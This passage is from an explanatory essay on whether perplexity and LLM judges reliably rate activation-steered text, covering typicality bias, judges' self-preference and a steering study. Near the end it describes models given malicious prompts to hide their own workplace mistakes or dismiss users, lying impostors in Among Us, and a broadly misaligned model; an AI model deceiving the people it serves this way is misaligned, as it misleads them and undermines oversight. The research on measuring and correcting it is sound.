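The peak also depends on the prompt. For one prompt, 99.5 per cent of GPT-2's random samples had a log-likelihood below −58, so almost none fell into the trap. For some other prompts, nearly half the samples were above −58. A single likelihood threshold would therefore flag very different shares of samples depending on the prompt.

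Two texts with the same likelihood can also differ in quality. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues paired samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 with ordinary random samples that had the same total log-likelihood. Raters clearly preferred the low-temperature samples. One likely reason is that a random sample can contain an absurd word whose low likelihood is offset by several very predictable words, whereas low-temperature sampling rarely picks an absurd word.

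They also built a sampler that favoured probable continuations but rejected any beyond the peak. Raters liked its output less than that of any standard sampling method in the comparison, although it should have done well if likelihood were a good stand-in for quality up to the peak.

### The expected information hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with a surprisal of 51 nats, but nobody would expect to see it. A typical sequence has about 60 heads and a surprisal of about 67 nats, the entropy of 100 flips.

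Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, apply this reasoning to text. Their expected information hypothesis is that text seems human when its total surprisal is close to the entropy of natural language. They estimate that entropy with a language model. In the notation of the cross-entropy score, a response $y$ to a context $c$ should satisfy

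$$H_{\text{ref}}(c) - \varepsilon \;\le\; -\log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid c) \;\le\; H_{\text{ref}}(c) + \varepsilon$$

Here $H_{\text{ref}}(c)$ is the average total surprisal of the model's own random responses to the context $c$, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin. The argument is that readers struggle with text that carries too much information and are bored by text that carries too little.

To test this, Meister and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on stories and used a separate model to summarise news articles. They generated text with several methods, including random sampling, beam search and always taking the most probable token. For each method and task, five people rated each of 200 texts from 0 to 7. They judged stories on fluency and naturalness, and summaries on quality and accuracy. For each prompt, the researchers estimated the entropy from 100 random samples and set $\varepsilon$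 to one standard deviation of the samples' surprisal.

In the story task, the surprisal of human-written texts and top-rated generated texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated generated texts tended to have much lower surprisal. Texts inside the interval had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside it. The best texts also fell inside the interval more often than random samples did.

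However, fewer than 5 per cent of the rated texts had a surprisal above the interval, because most of the generation methods favour probable text. The experiment supports the claim that overly predictable text reads badly, but it barely tests the claim about overly surprising text. Meister and colleagues point out that other work often finds extremely improbable text incoherent, but that is little evidence about text slightly above the interval, where a well-steered reply is likely to fall.

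A surprisal near the entropy also does not guarantee quality. Franca and Tong's periodic generator wrote nonsense with almost the same perplexity as real text.

A matched baseline can serve as an estimate of the entropy, so the hypothesis gives a reason to be as suspicious of text far below the baseline as of text far above it. This supports setting both a lower and an upper limit on acceptable text, though the best steered replies may fall somewhat above the baseline when the target trait is rare.

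The hypothesis is about whole texts and doesn't apply as well to single words. Locally typical sampling, a later method by the same four researchers, keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy of the model's prediction. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the tokens in human writing such rules would discard. With settings that kept 92 per cent of the model's probability, locally typical sampling and ordinary top-p sampling each discarded 8.8 per cent. Closeness to the entropy was therefore no better than probability at identifying the words people use.

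Human writing often contains words that a model ranks low. When Garcés Arias and colleagues scored human text with three GPT-2 models, 42 per cent of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, were outside the model's ten most probable choices, compared with 12 per cent for function words, such as "the" and "of". So a text can have ordinary average surprisal even when many of its informative words are surprising.

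### Raters who prefer probable text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to contradict the likelihood trap. They find that people comparing chatbot responses tend to prefer the one to which a base model (a model without chat training) assigns a higher probability, even when both are equally correct. They call this typicality bias and link it to psychological findings that people like what is familiar and judge statements that are easy to process to be truer and better.

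They model a rater's reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how well the response does the task, $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more probable of two equally good responses tends to get the higher rating.

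To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts which response has the higher helpfulness rating:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\bar\ell_A - \bar\ell_B)}}$$

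Here $\bar\ell_A$ and $\bar\ell_B$ are the two responses' average log-likelihoods per token, which are their cross-entropy scores with the sign reversed. A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as another predictor.

| Base model | Pairs | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 |
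| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 |

The standard errors are 0.07 for equally correct pairs and 0.05 for all pairs, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The effect is modest, though. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, a response with half the perplexity of its rival has a 60 per cent chance of being chosen, compared with 50 per cent if perplexity had no effect, so many other things evidently influence the choice.

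Zhang, Yu and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller base models. The preferred response was more probable in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so 51.6 per cent is indistinguishable from chance. These comparisons don't control for correctness, and in one dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4, not people, chose the preferred responses.

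Length may explain part of the HelpSteer result. Longer responses tend to have a lower average surprisal, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues mention that models trained on human preferences can be biased towards length. Their regression does not adjust for length. Two responses with the same correctness rating may also differ in how correct they are.

Typicality bias matters for the reference model too, because developers train many chat models on human preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues show that, among equally good responses, the best strategy under such training is to give each response a probability proportional to

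$$P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the base model. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose four equally good one-word answers have base probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If $\gamma$ is 2, the most common answer rises to 0.94 and each of the others falls to 0.02, so the surprisal of a less common answer goes up from 2.3 nats to 4.0. A reference model with this training would penalise an unusual but equally good answer more heavily than its base model would. The regression does not reveal how large $\gamma$ is in practice, because it uses the average log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the total.

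### Do the findings conflict?

The likelihood trap and typicality bias are compatible if they apply to different ranges of likelihood. Preference datasets consist mostly of serious attempts to answer a question, so few of the responses should be repetitive loops. The regression also fits a single slope, which will be positive if quality rises with likelihood for most pairs, even if raters dislike a few extremely predictable responses. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues also found that quality rose with likelihood over most of the range.

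Whether more probable text appears to get better or worse ratings can depend on the range of texts compared. Meister and colleagues included several methods that seek out probable text, so their worst texts were mostly too predictable. In the main experiment of Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, which compared sampling methods, unrestricted random sampling got the worst ratings because its text was too improbable.

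Typicality bias is harder to reconcile with the expected information hypothesis. If readers like text best when its surprisal equals the model's entropy, they should not prefer a response that is more probable than average. The peak that Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues found favours typicality bias. Holtzman and colleagues scored text with a GPT-2 model of the same size, which allows a rough comparison in nats per token.

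| Text | Average surprisal |
|---|---|
| Peak of the human ratings | 1.94 |
| Human writing | 2.52 |
| The model's own random samples | 3.12 |

Raters seem to have liked text that was more predictable than the average human passage and much more predictable than the model's random output. The two studies used different passages and lengths, so the gaps are approximate. GPT-2's entropy is also a poor estimate of the entropy of natural language, because its random samples are much more surprising than human writing. That difference might be smaller with a stronger model, and ratings might then peak nearer the entropy.

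The raters in these studies also judged different qualities. Meister and colleagues asked whether a story was fluent and natural, while the HelpSteer regression predicts how helpful a response seemed. A familiar, predictable answer may be helpful without being especially natural.

The reference model assigns higher likelihood to familiar wording. If raters also prefer familiar wording, their ratings can agree with the likelihood scores for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the text. The stock reply that there are "many different ways to remove a stain" might receive both a high rating and a high likelihood. Agreement with human ratings would then be weak evidence that the score detects good writing.

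### Evidence from style transfer

Before steering became common, researchers compared perplexity with human ratings in style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021) lists perplexity under a language model as a typical measure of fluency for rewrites between formal and informal English.

*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) tested how well perplexity agrees with human fluency ratings. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-2 on formal sentences and another on informal ones, then scored each rewritten sentence with the copy that matched its intended style.

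| Comparison | Informal to formal | Formal to informal |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of 8 systems (Pearson's $r$) | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 320 individual sentences (Kendall's $\tau$) | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The figures are absolute values, since lower perplexity should go with a higher rating. Kendall's $\tau$ compares how two measures rank every pair of items. If ties are ignored, a value of 0.52 means that the sentence with lower perplexity was also the one raters judged more fluent in 76 per cent of pairs. A value of 0.35 corresponds to 68 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

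Averaging over many sentences removes much of the noise, so perplexity may be more reliable for comparing two steering strengths than for finding the bad replies at one strength. But the correlations between averages are imprecise because they come from only eight systems. A correlation of 0.65 from eight points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.9.

Perplexity matched human ratings less closely when the target style was informal, even though the scoring model had been trained on informal sentences. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty people have in judging the fluency of informal writing. Steering towards slang or strong emotion could cause the same problem, and a low correlation would then reflect noise in the ratings as well as faults in the score.

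Later results are less encouraging. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025), which covers English, Hindi and Bengali, reports that GPT-2's perplexity had only limited correlations with human fluency ratings. Training GPT-2 further helped only marginally. A multilingual model with further training did moderately better, which suggests that the choice of reference model was part of the problem.

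### What readers made of steered text

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings of steered text from 190 people for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama-3-8B towards six emotions by adding a vector at every layer, at strengths from 0 to 0.35. The 19 prompts included "Compare the quality of coffee and tea". Ten people read the responses to each prompt and rated how intense each emotion was and how comprehensible the text was, both from 0 to 7.

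| Target emotion | Rating | Strength 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Intensity | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 |
| Anger | Comprehensibility | 5.91 | 5.66 | 5.16 | 4.10 |
| Disgust | Intensity | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 |
| Disgust | Comprehensibility | 5.83 | 5.70 | 4.66 | 2.77 |
| Fear | Intensity | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 |
| Fear | Comprehensibility | 5.79 | 5.69 | 5.22 | 4.11 |

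Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, because comprehensibility declines beyond it. But at 0.15, disgust had gained only 30 per cent of the intensity it would gain by 0.35. At 0.25 it had gained 92 per cent, and comprehensibility had fallen by 1.2 points. Between 0.25 and 0.35, comprehensibility fell by another 1.9 points, while disgust increased very little. Whether 0.15 or 0.25 is better depends on how much comprehensibility a user will give up for a stronger effect.

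Too much steering could also weaken the emotion itself. Readers' ratings of joy rose from 2.57 without steering to 4.63 at a strength of 0.30, then fell to 3.83 at 0.35. Steering towards surprise never worked, and its intensity fell from 1.47 without steering to 1.18 at the highest strength.

The study measured word-count entropy but not likelihood. For anger, disgust, fear and surprise, entropy was fairly stable up to a steering strength of about 0.15 to 0.2 and then declined, roughly where comprehensibility began to fall. If the vocabulary narrowed because the text was repetitive, a reference model would probably have predicted the worst responses more easily, and their likelihood scores could have improved while readers understood them less.

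In their abstract, Diallo and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of quality, but in the body of the paper, this figure compares human and classifier ratings of emotional intensity. They say that the human and automatic curves for comprehensibility align closely, but they give no correlation. They also note that readers may have interpreted comprehensibility differently, with some judging grammar and others how dense the ideas were.

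Macocco and colleagues' steering study used human raters to check an LLM judge. So did *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, in which 23 people rated 296 responses for the target concept, fluency and relevance. A targeted search found no study that directly correlates reference likelihood with human ratings of steered text.

The closest result comes from *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), which changes a model's input instead of its activations. Its algorithms rewrite part of a prompt, often token by token, until the prompt strongly triggers a chosen feature inside the model or changes what the model writes next. On a sample of these texts, human fluency ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with likelihood, far stronger than in style transfer.

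The type of text may explain much of the difference. One rewritten sentence reads "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", while another begins "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance". Both people and language models can easily tell these apart. Graham and colleagues warn that a very low cross-entropy often means repetition, and they exclude texts with a cross-entropy below 3 or above 9 from their reported results.

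A single steering experiment may produce text on both sides of the likelihood trap. These invented figures show what could happen as steering strength increases.

| Steering strength | Average surprisal | Readers' rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Low | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| Middle | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| High | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Very high | 0.4 | 2.0 |

As steering increases from none to the middle strength, surprisal rises and ratings fall, with a correlation of −0.99 between them. At the two highest strengths the text starts to loop, so surprisal and ratings both drop. The correlation across all five rows is +0.79, which on its own would suggest that readers prefer surprising text.

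## How the score compares with LLM judges

Human ratings of steered text are scarce, but LLM judges can rate thousands of samples. Two 2026 studies measured both perplexity and LLM-judged fluency on the same texts. Macocco and colleagues covered a wide mix of methods, while Pan and colleagues used mild steering.

### Forty-eight averages

Macocco and colleagues tried to make models write about a chosen concept. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of four models (Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3-3B). The 60 concepts included "carrot", "kidney" and broad categories such as "sport". The prompts, such as "Tell a story" and "Describe a place", did not mention any of the concepts. The study compared five methods, and the last three in this table are steering methods.

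| Method | How it introduces the concept |
|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts a sentence naming the concept as the model's speciality before the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Trains a small set of added weights on 400 sentences about the concept |
| CAA | Adds the average difference between activations for text with and without the concept |
| ITI | Adds a vector taken from a classifier that separates those two kinds of activations |
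| Linear AcT | Applies a linear map that moves activations for text without the concept towards those for text with it |

The 400 sentences came from another model, Mistral-7B-instruct, and were a mixture of facts and one-sentence stories.

For each combination of concept, method and model, the researchers generated 1,000 continuations. They measured perplexity with OLMo2-13B and used the instruction-tuned OLMo2-32B to rate fluency from 0 to 2. They then averaged the results for each of eight model versions under each of the five methods and with no intervention, which gave 48 averages. Across these averages, judged fluency had a Spearman correlation of 0 with perplexity and 0.81 with the type-token ratio.

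To check the judge, the researchers rated about 1,200 of the continuations themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced them. Their fluency ratings matched the judge's for 1,004 texts (85 per cent), differed by one point for 169 and by two points for 15. The average difference was 0.17 points, compared with about 0.44 if the same ratings were paired at random. This gives a weighted kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa is well below 85 per cent because many of the exact matches could have arisen by chance.

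The researchers agreed more with each other than with the judge, with an average kappa of 0.82 on 30 shared texts, although that figure combines fluency with the other criteria. The judge is therefore imperfect, but noise in its ratings can't explain the zero correlation, because the type-token ratio correlated strongly with the same ratings.

### Why the type-token ratio did so well

The looping sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them distinct, so its type-token ratio is 0.6. When the sentence is repeated ten times, the ratio falls to 0.06. Repetition was the most visible fault in the steered text, so a measure of repetition had a good chance of predicting the ratings.

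The judge's instructions also contributed to its agreement with the type-token ratio. They give "repetitive" as an example of text that deserves a 0 for fluency, so the judge was partly rating repetition, which the ratio also measures. If the instructions had mentioned only grammar, the two might have agreed less.

Length may also have contributed, since longer texts tend to repeat words such as "the" and "of", which lowers their type-token ratio. Macocco and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models, especially after fine-tuning, tended to write shorter texts with a higher type-token ratio. These models also had nearly perfect fluency ratings, so some of the correlation could reflect the difference between base and instruction-tuned models.

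The type-token ratio doesn't measure grammar. The broken reply from earlier, "Rinse it with in cold waters the stain is rub", has ten different words and a perfect ratio of 1. Macocco and colleagues warn that the measure may not be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler damage. They also suggest that steering methods might improve if developers trained them to maximise the ratio. That seems risky, because a model can raise its ratio by replacing repeated words with odd ones.

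### What the zero means

These invented averages show how perplexity and fluency can have an overall correlation of 0 when strong but opposite relationships in different kinds of text cancel out.

| Kind of reply | Perplexity | Judged fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | 4 | 0.6 |
| Plain | 6 | 1.9 |
| Broken grammar | 14 | 0.4 |
| Ornate | 17 | 1.8 |

Lower perplexity goes with higher fluency when we compare only the plain and broken replies, as users of the score assume, but with lower fluency when we compare only the looping and ornate ones. Across all four rows, the Spearman correlation is exactly 0.

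Macocco and colleagues describe all four kinds of text. Steering produced many of the loops, and fine-tuning produced much of the ornate prose, probably because the training sentences included little stories. Perplexity scores therefore tended to make steering look better than it was and fine-tuning look worse. A researcher comparing the two approaches by perplexity could easily choose the worse one.

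Someone tuning a single steering method wants to know whether perplexity gets worse as the steering strength rises and the text deteriorates. The 48 averages don't show this, because they compare methods and models rather than several strengths of one method. Without the ornate fine-tuned text, the correlation might be stronger in the expected direction, or repetitive loops at the strongest settings might reverse it.

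Half of the averages come from instruction-tuned models, which steering barely affected. Their fluency was close to the maximum of 2, so their ranking depends on small differences and is harder for any measure to predict.

Macocco and colleagues conclude that perplexity is unreliable for assessing individual texts, but they calculated the zero correlation from averages over thousands of texts. The correlation across individual texts could be different.

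If the 48 averages were independent, a measured correlation of 0 would be compatible with a true value between about −0.28 and 0.28. The real uncertainty is larger because the averages share models and methods. Even so, the result makes a strong relationship across this mix of methods very unlikely.

### When steering is mild

Pan and colleagues tested one steering method at two strengths and measured the text with both reference-model likelihood and an LLM judge, which is rare. They steered towards one of four values, moving the activations by about 15 per cent of their length. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5 and was told to consider only the writing and ignore the topic.

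On the first 50 questions, perplexity rose slightly with plain steering and a little more with the version that corrects for overlap between values. Average fluency fell from 4.16 to 3.98 with plain steering and to 4.00 with the corrected version. The unsteered text scored best on both measures, but plain steering came second on perplexity and the corrected version came second on fluency.

A larger test used 100 questions and added an instruction to emphasise the target value. The "net effect" in this table is how often an LLM judge found more emphasis on that value than in the unsteered answer, minus the same figure for the other three values.

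| Condition | Net effect (percentage points) | Median perplexity | Judged fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 2.19 | 4.15 |
| Instruction only | 17.1 | 2.32 | 4.03 |
| Corrected steering, strength 26 | 12.9 | 2.48 | 3.97 |
| Instruction and steering, strength 13 | 27.7 | 2.49 | 3.99 |
| Instruction and steering, strength 26 | 37.3 | 2.79 | 4.01 |

Doubling the steering strength in the last two rows raised the median perplexity by 12 per cent, or about 0.11 nats per token. Judged fluency changed by only 0.02, which is probably noise. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5, an average of 400 ratings would have a standard error of 0.025.

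There are two plausible explanations. Perplexity may have reflected slight damage that a five-point scale is too coarse to show. Or the answers may have contained more of the target value, which would make them less likely under the unsteered reference model. The increase in the net effect, from 27.7 to 37.3 points, supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

The rank correlation between perplexity and fluency is −0.6 across all five rows, −0.2 without the unsteered row and +1 across the three steered rows. When all the texts are about equally fluent, the choice of rows can determine the result. Pan and colleagues also sampled the instruction-only answers at a temperature of 0.7 but always took the most probable token for the answers with corrected steering alone, which tends to lower perplexity. The perplexity gap between those two rows may therefore understate the effect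 of steering.

These results suggest that a small rise in perplexity is not a concern. They can't show whether perplexity would have indicated a problem at the strength where the text began to become incoherent, because none of these settings was that strong.

### Judges may favour probable text

Researchers can compute perplexity without using an LLM judge, but the two measures aren't necessarily independent, because the judge is also trained to predict text. If the judge gives higher ratings to text that it assigns high probability, some of its agreement with perplexity comes from that tendency.

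Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, called this tendency likelihood bias. They measured it by comparing a judge's scores with human scores:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \rho\big(\log P(y \mid x),\; s_{\text{judge}}(y) - s_{\text{human}}(y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the text, $x$ is the input together with the task description, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. The scores $s$ are on a common scale. A positive result means the judge overrates probable text and underrates improbable text, relative to people. Subtracting the human score matters because probable text may really be better.

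They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B as judges on two human-rated datasets, one of 2,846 sentences that systems had written from structured data and one of 4,221 grammatical corrections.

| Task | Criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text | Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Data to text | Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Data to text | All five criteria | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grammar correction | Fluency | 0.36 | 0.16 |
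| Grammar correction | Grammar | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Grammar correction | Both criteria | 0.43 | 0.21 |

In data-to-text tasks, the bias was smaller for fluency than for relevance. Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood is more closely related to fluency than to relevance, so a judge that relies on it makes fewer mistakes when scoring fluency. This is somewhat reassuring for steering studies, which usually compare perplexity with judged fluency.

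GPT-3.5's likelihoods were not available for the calculation, so the researchers used Llama2-13B's instead. GPT-3.5 still had the larger bias. A judge can apparently favour text to which a different company's model assigns high probability, so using an external reference model doesn't guarantee independence from the judge.

The formula uses the total log-likelihood, which falls as a text gets longer, so a judge that scored long texts too low would also get a positive BiasScore, even if it did not favor predictable wording.

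Ohi and colleagues partly corrected the bias by putting eight of the most biased examples, with their human scores, in the judge's prompt. On data-to-text generation, this reduced Llama2-13B's overall bias from 0.17 to 0.02. GPT-3.5's bias fell only from 0.38 to 0.32, but its correlation with human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much LLM judges favour their own answers. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models, and had eight of those models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight.

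To look for a cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the judges they could test favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, and for most of them it made little difference whether that answer was their own. The researchers therefore suggest that judges prefer their own text because it is familiar to them. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, so they did not test this explanation on it.

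### How much does likelihood explain?

More recent studies support part of this explanation. For *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four model families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. No model judged its own answers, but each judged answers from a smaller or larger model in its family. In all four families, answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other three judges.

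Judges also assigned much higher probability to text from their own model family. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the same family and −1.38 for the rest, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4. After adjusting for quality and length, Awuni and colleagues estimated that sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by 35 per cent. When they also adjusted for likelihood, the increase was 12 per cent. The underlying coefficient fell by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

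The researchers caution that this doesn't prove likelihood causes the preference. A feature of style could make an answer both more predictable and more attractive to the judge. An experiment to test for causation would need to change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

Other results leave more of the bias unexplained. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, with one answer in English and the other in another language. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in the answers' log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so a linear relationship accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. Judges still favoured some languages when the two answers had equal perplexity.

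Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured how often a judge passed its own output on a test that the output had failed, and divided this by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 for programming problems. It was 1.03 for medical conversations, where a vote among judges replaced the program. If familiarity, as measured by perplexity, fully explained the bias, both ratios should have been about 1. But a quarter is a wide range, so a judge's own outputs may still have had lower perplexity than the others in it.

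Likelihood bias seems real, but it seems to explain only part of judges' self-preference. None of these studies used steered text, and the perplexity analyses did not cover the strongest commercial judges. Training may also change the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of a response and the data used in a judge's later training affected the judge's self-preference.

### Why agreement can mislead

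Suppose half of all steered replies are good. A judge and a perplexity threshold each approve 80 per cent of the good replies and 20 per cent of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, a reply that both approve is very likely to be good. Now suppose the threshold tends to approve the same bad replies as the judge, while their errors on good replies remain independent.

| Share of the judge's wrong approvals that the threshold repeats | Chance that a reply approved by both is good |
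|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 94% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 100% | 76% |

With the judge's approval alone, the chance is 80 per cent. In the last row, adding the threshold makes the result slightly worse, because it rejects some good replies without catching any of the bad ones the judge missed. Each signal's accuracy is the same in every row, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

Bland text probably explains some of the overlap between the score and LLM judges, as it does with human raters who prefer familiar wording. Length could also contribute, because some judges favour longer answers, which also tend to have lower average surprisal.

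Errors also overlap between judges from different companies. Pombal and colleagues looked at programming tests that every model had failed, so "fail" was always the right verdict. Five judges from different families still agreed more often than chance about which failures to pass (0.154, where chance would give 0). The figure was 0.308 for a set of instruction-following tasks, although only 60 cases qualified. Since the right answer never varied, this agreement came entirely from shared mistakes.

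Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on pairs in which the answer that looks better on the surface is worse. On average, the judges matched the human label 45.6 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would have been right 79.9 per cent of the time. The study shows that a large panel of judges can share a bias that leads them to the wrong answer, though it did not measure likelihood.

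Perplexity counts as independent evidence only if its errors are unrelated to the judge's errors among texts of equal quality. Using a different company's model or a different calculation may help, but neither guarantees this. Adding more LLM judges doesn't guarantee it either. *Beyond the Surface* measures self-preference against the verdicts of three other LLMs, and this comparison can reveal one judge's peculiarities but not a bias that all of them share.

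A direct test requires people to rate a sample of steered replies. Researchers could then subtract those ratings from the judge's and check whether the difference correlates with surprisal under the reference model. This would apply Ohi and colleagues' BiasScore to steered text. Average surprisal would be preferable because it reduces the effect of length. Macocco and colleagues could run this test on the 1,200 continuations they rated by hand.

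Disagreement between a judge and the score is easier to interpret than agreement. If a judge gives a low rating to repetitive text with very low perplexity, a shared preference for probable text can't be the reason. In the study by Macocco and colleagues, the judge and the reference model both came from the OLMo2 family. Any preference they shared should have made fluency ratings and perplexity agree more, but the correlation was 0.

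## Likelihood, embedding similarity and pairwise comparison in one study

Herbster and colleagues checked an LLM judge's scores for steered text in three ways. They measured how probable the text was under a reference model and how close its meaning was to that of well-behaved answers, and they had the judge choose between pairs of answers. They conclude that all three checks independently support the judge. The results only partly justify this conclusion, because the same judge made the pairwise choices and, on one of the two models, answers it rated as coherent had poor likelihood scores.

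### Steering against a malicious prompt

Each experiment starts with a system prompt that makes the model misbehave. In the honesty task, the model has made a mistake at work, and the prompt tells it to deflect when the person affected asks about it. In the compassion task, users describe emotionally difficult situations, and the prompt tells the model to be dismissive. Steering has to restore honesty or compassion while the system prompt stays in place. Herbster and colleagues tested 112 honesty scenarios and 40 compassion prompts on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B.

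They compared the steered answers with two sets of unsteered answers, an aligned baseline generated under a well-intentioned system prompt and a malicious baseline generated under the malicious one.

To find a steering vector, they had the model answer training questions under both kinds of prompt, averaged its activations over each answer, and trained a classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier provides a direction, which serves as the steering vector, and a boundary between aligned and misaligned activations. A token's projection is its position along that direction. The study compares three ways of using it:

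- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target-projection steering moves every token on the wrong side of the boundary to one fixed point on the right side.
- Mirror steering pushes each token on the wrong side across the boundary, by an amount proportional to its distance from the boundary.

Mirror steering with strength $\alpha$ moves a token's projection from $\rho$ to $\rho + 2\alpha(m-\rho)$, where $m$ is the boundary. A strength of 1 reflects the projection exactly across the boundary. In this invented example, the boundary is at 2 and a higher projection indicates more honesty.

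| Projection before steering | Uniform, adding 3 | Target projection, with the target at 5 | Mirror, strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The token in the last row was already on the honest side, and only uniform steering moves it.

### The judge's scores

The judge, GPT-oss-120B, gave each answer one score from 0 to 100 for the target trait and another for coherence. To score honesty, it also received a statement of what the model should have disclosed, so an answer that left out the mistake counted as dishonest. The coherence instructions covered fluency, structure, grammar and relevance.

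On Llama, the malicious prompt lowered honesty by 69 points and compassion by 56. At the best settings, steering brought honesty back to 62 to 77 and compassion to 71 to 78, depending on the method. Coherence was 87 to 89 in the honesty task and 87 to 95 in the compassion task. On Qwen, compassion reached about 75 to 80, close to the aligned baseline's 83. Honesty reached about 80 with uniform steering but only about 60 with the two selective methods, well short of the baseline's 94.

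Herbster and colleagues chose these settings by maximising the trait score among those that kept at least 90 per cent of the aligned baseline's coherence. This rule excluded settings with coherence scores below about 85, so the high coherence scores partly reflect the selection.

Besides the judge's scores, results from Among Us and MASK show a gain in honesty. In Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to their crewmates, the researchers steered only the two impostors, both played by Llama, towards honesty. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with target-projection steering and to 80 per cent with mirror steering. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6 per cent to 81.2 per cent with target-projection steering and to 75.5 per cent with mirror steering.

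The same vector also worked on a copy of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial data. Its MASK score rose from 46.2 per cent to 79.4 and 74.6. These results are good evidence that steering changed the model's honesty, but they provide little information about its prose, since an impostor that confesses loses the game even if its English is broken.

### How embedding similarity works

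Embedding similarity compares the vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ that an embedding model computes for two texts:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Herbster and colleagues used it to compare steered answers with the aligned baseline's answers.

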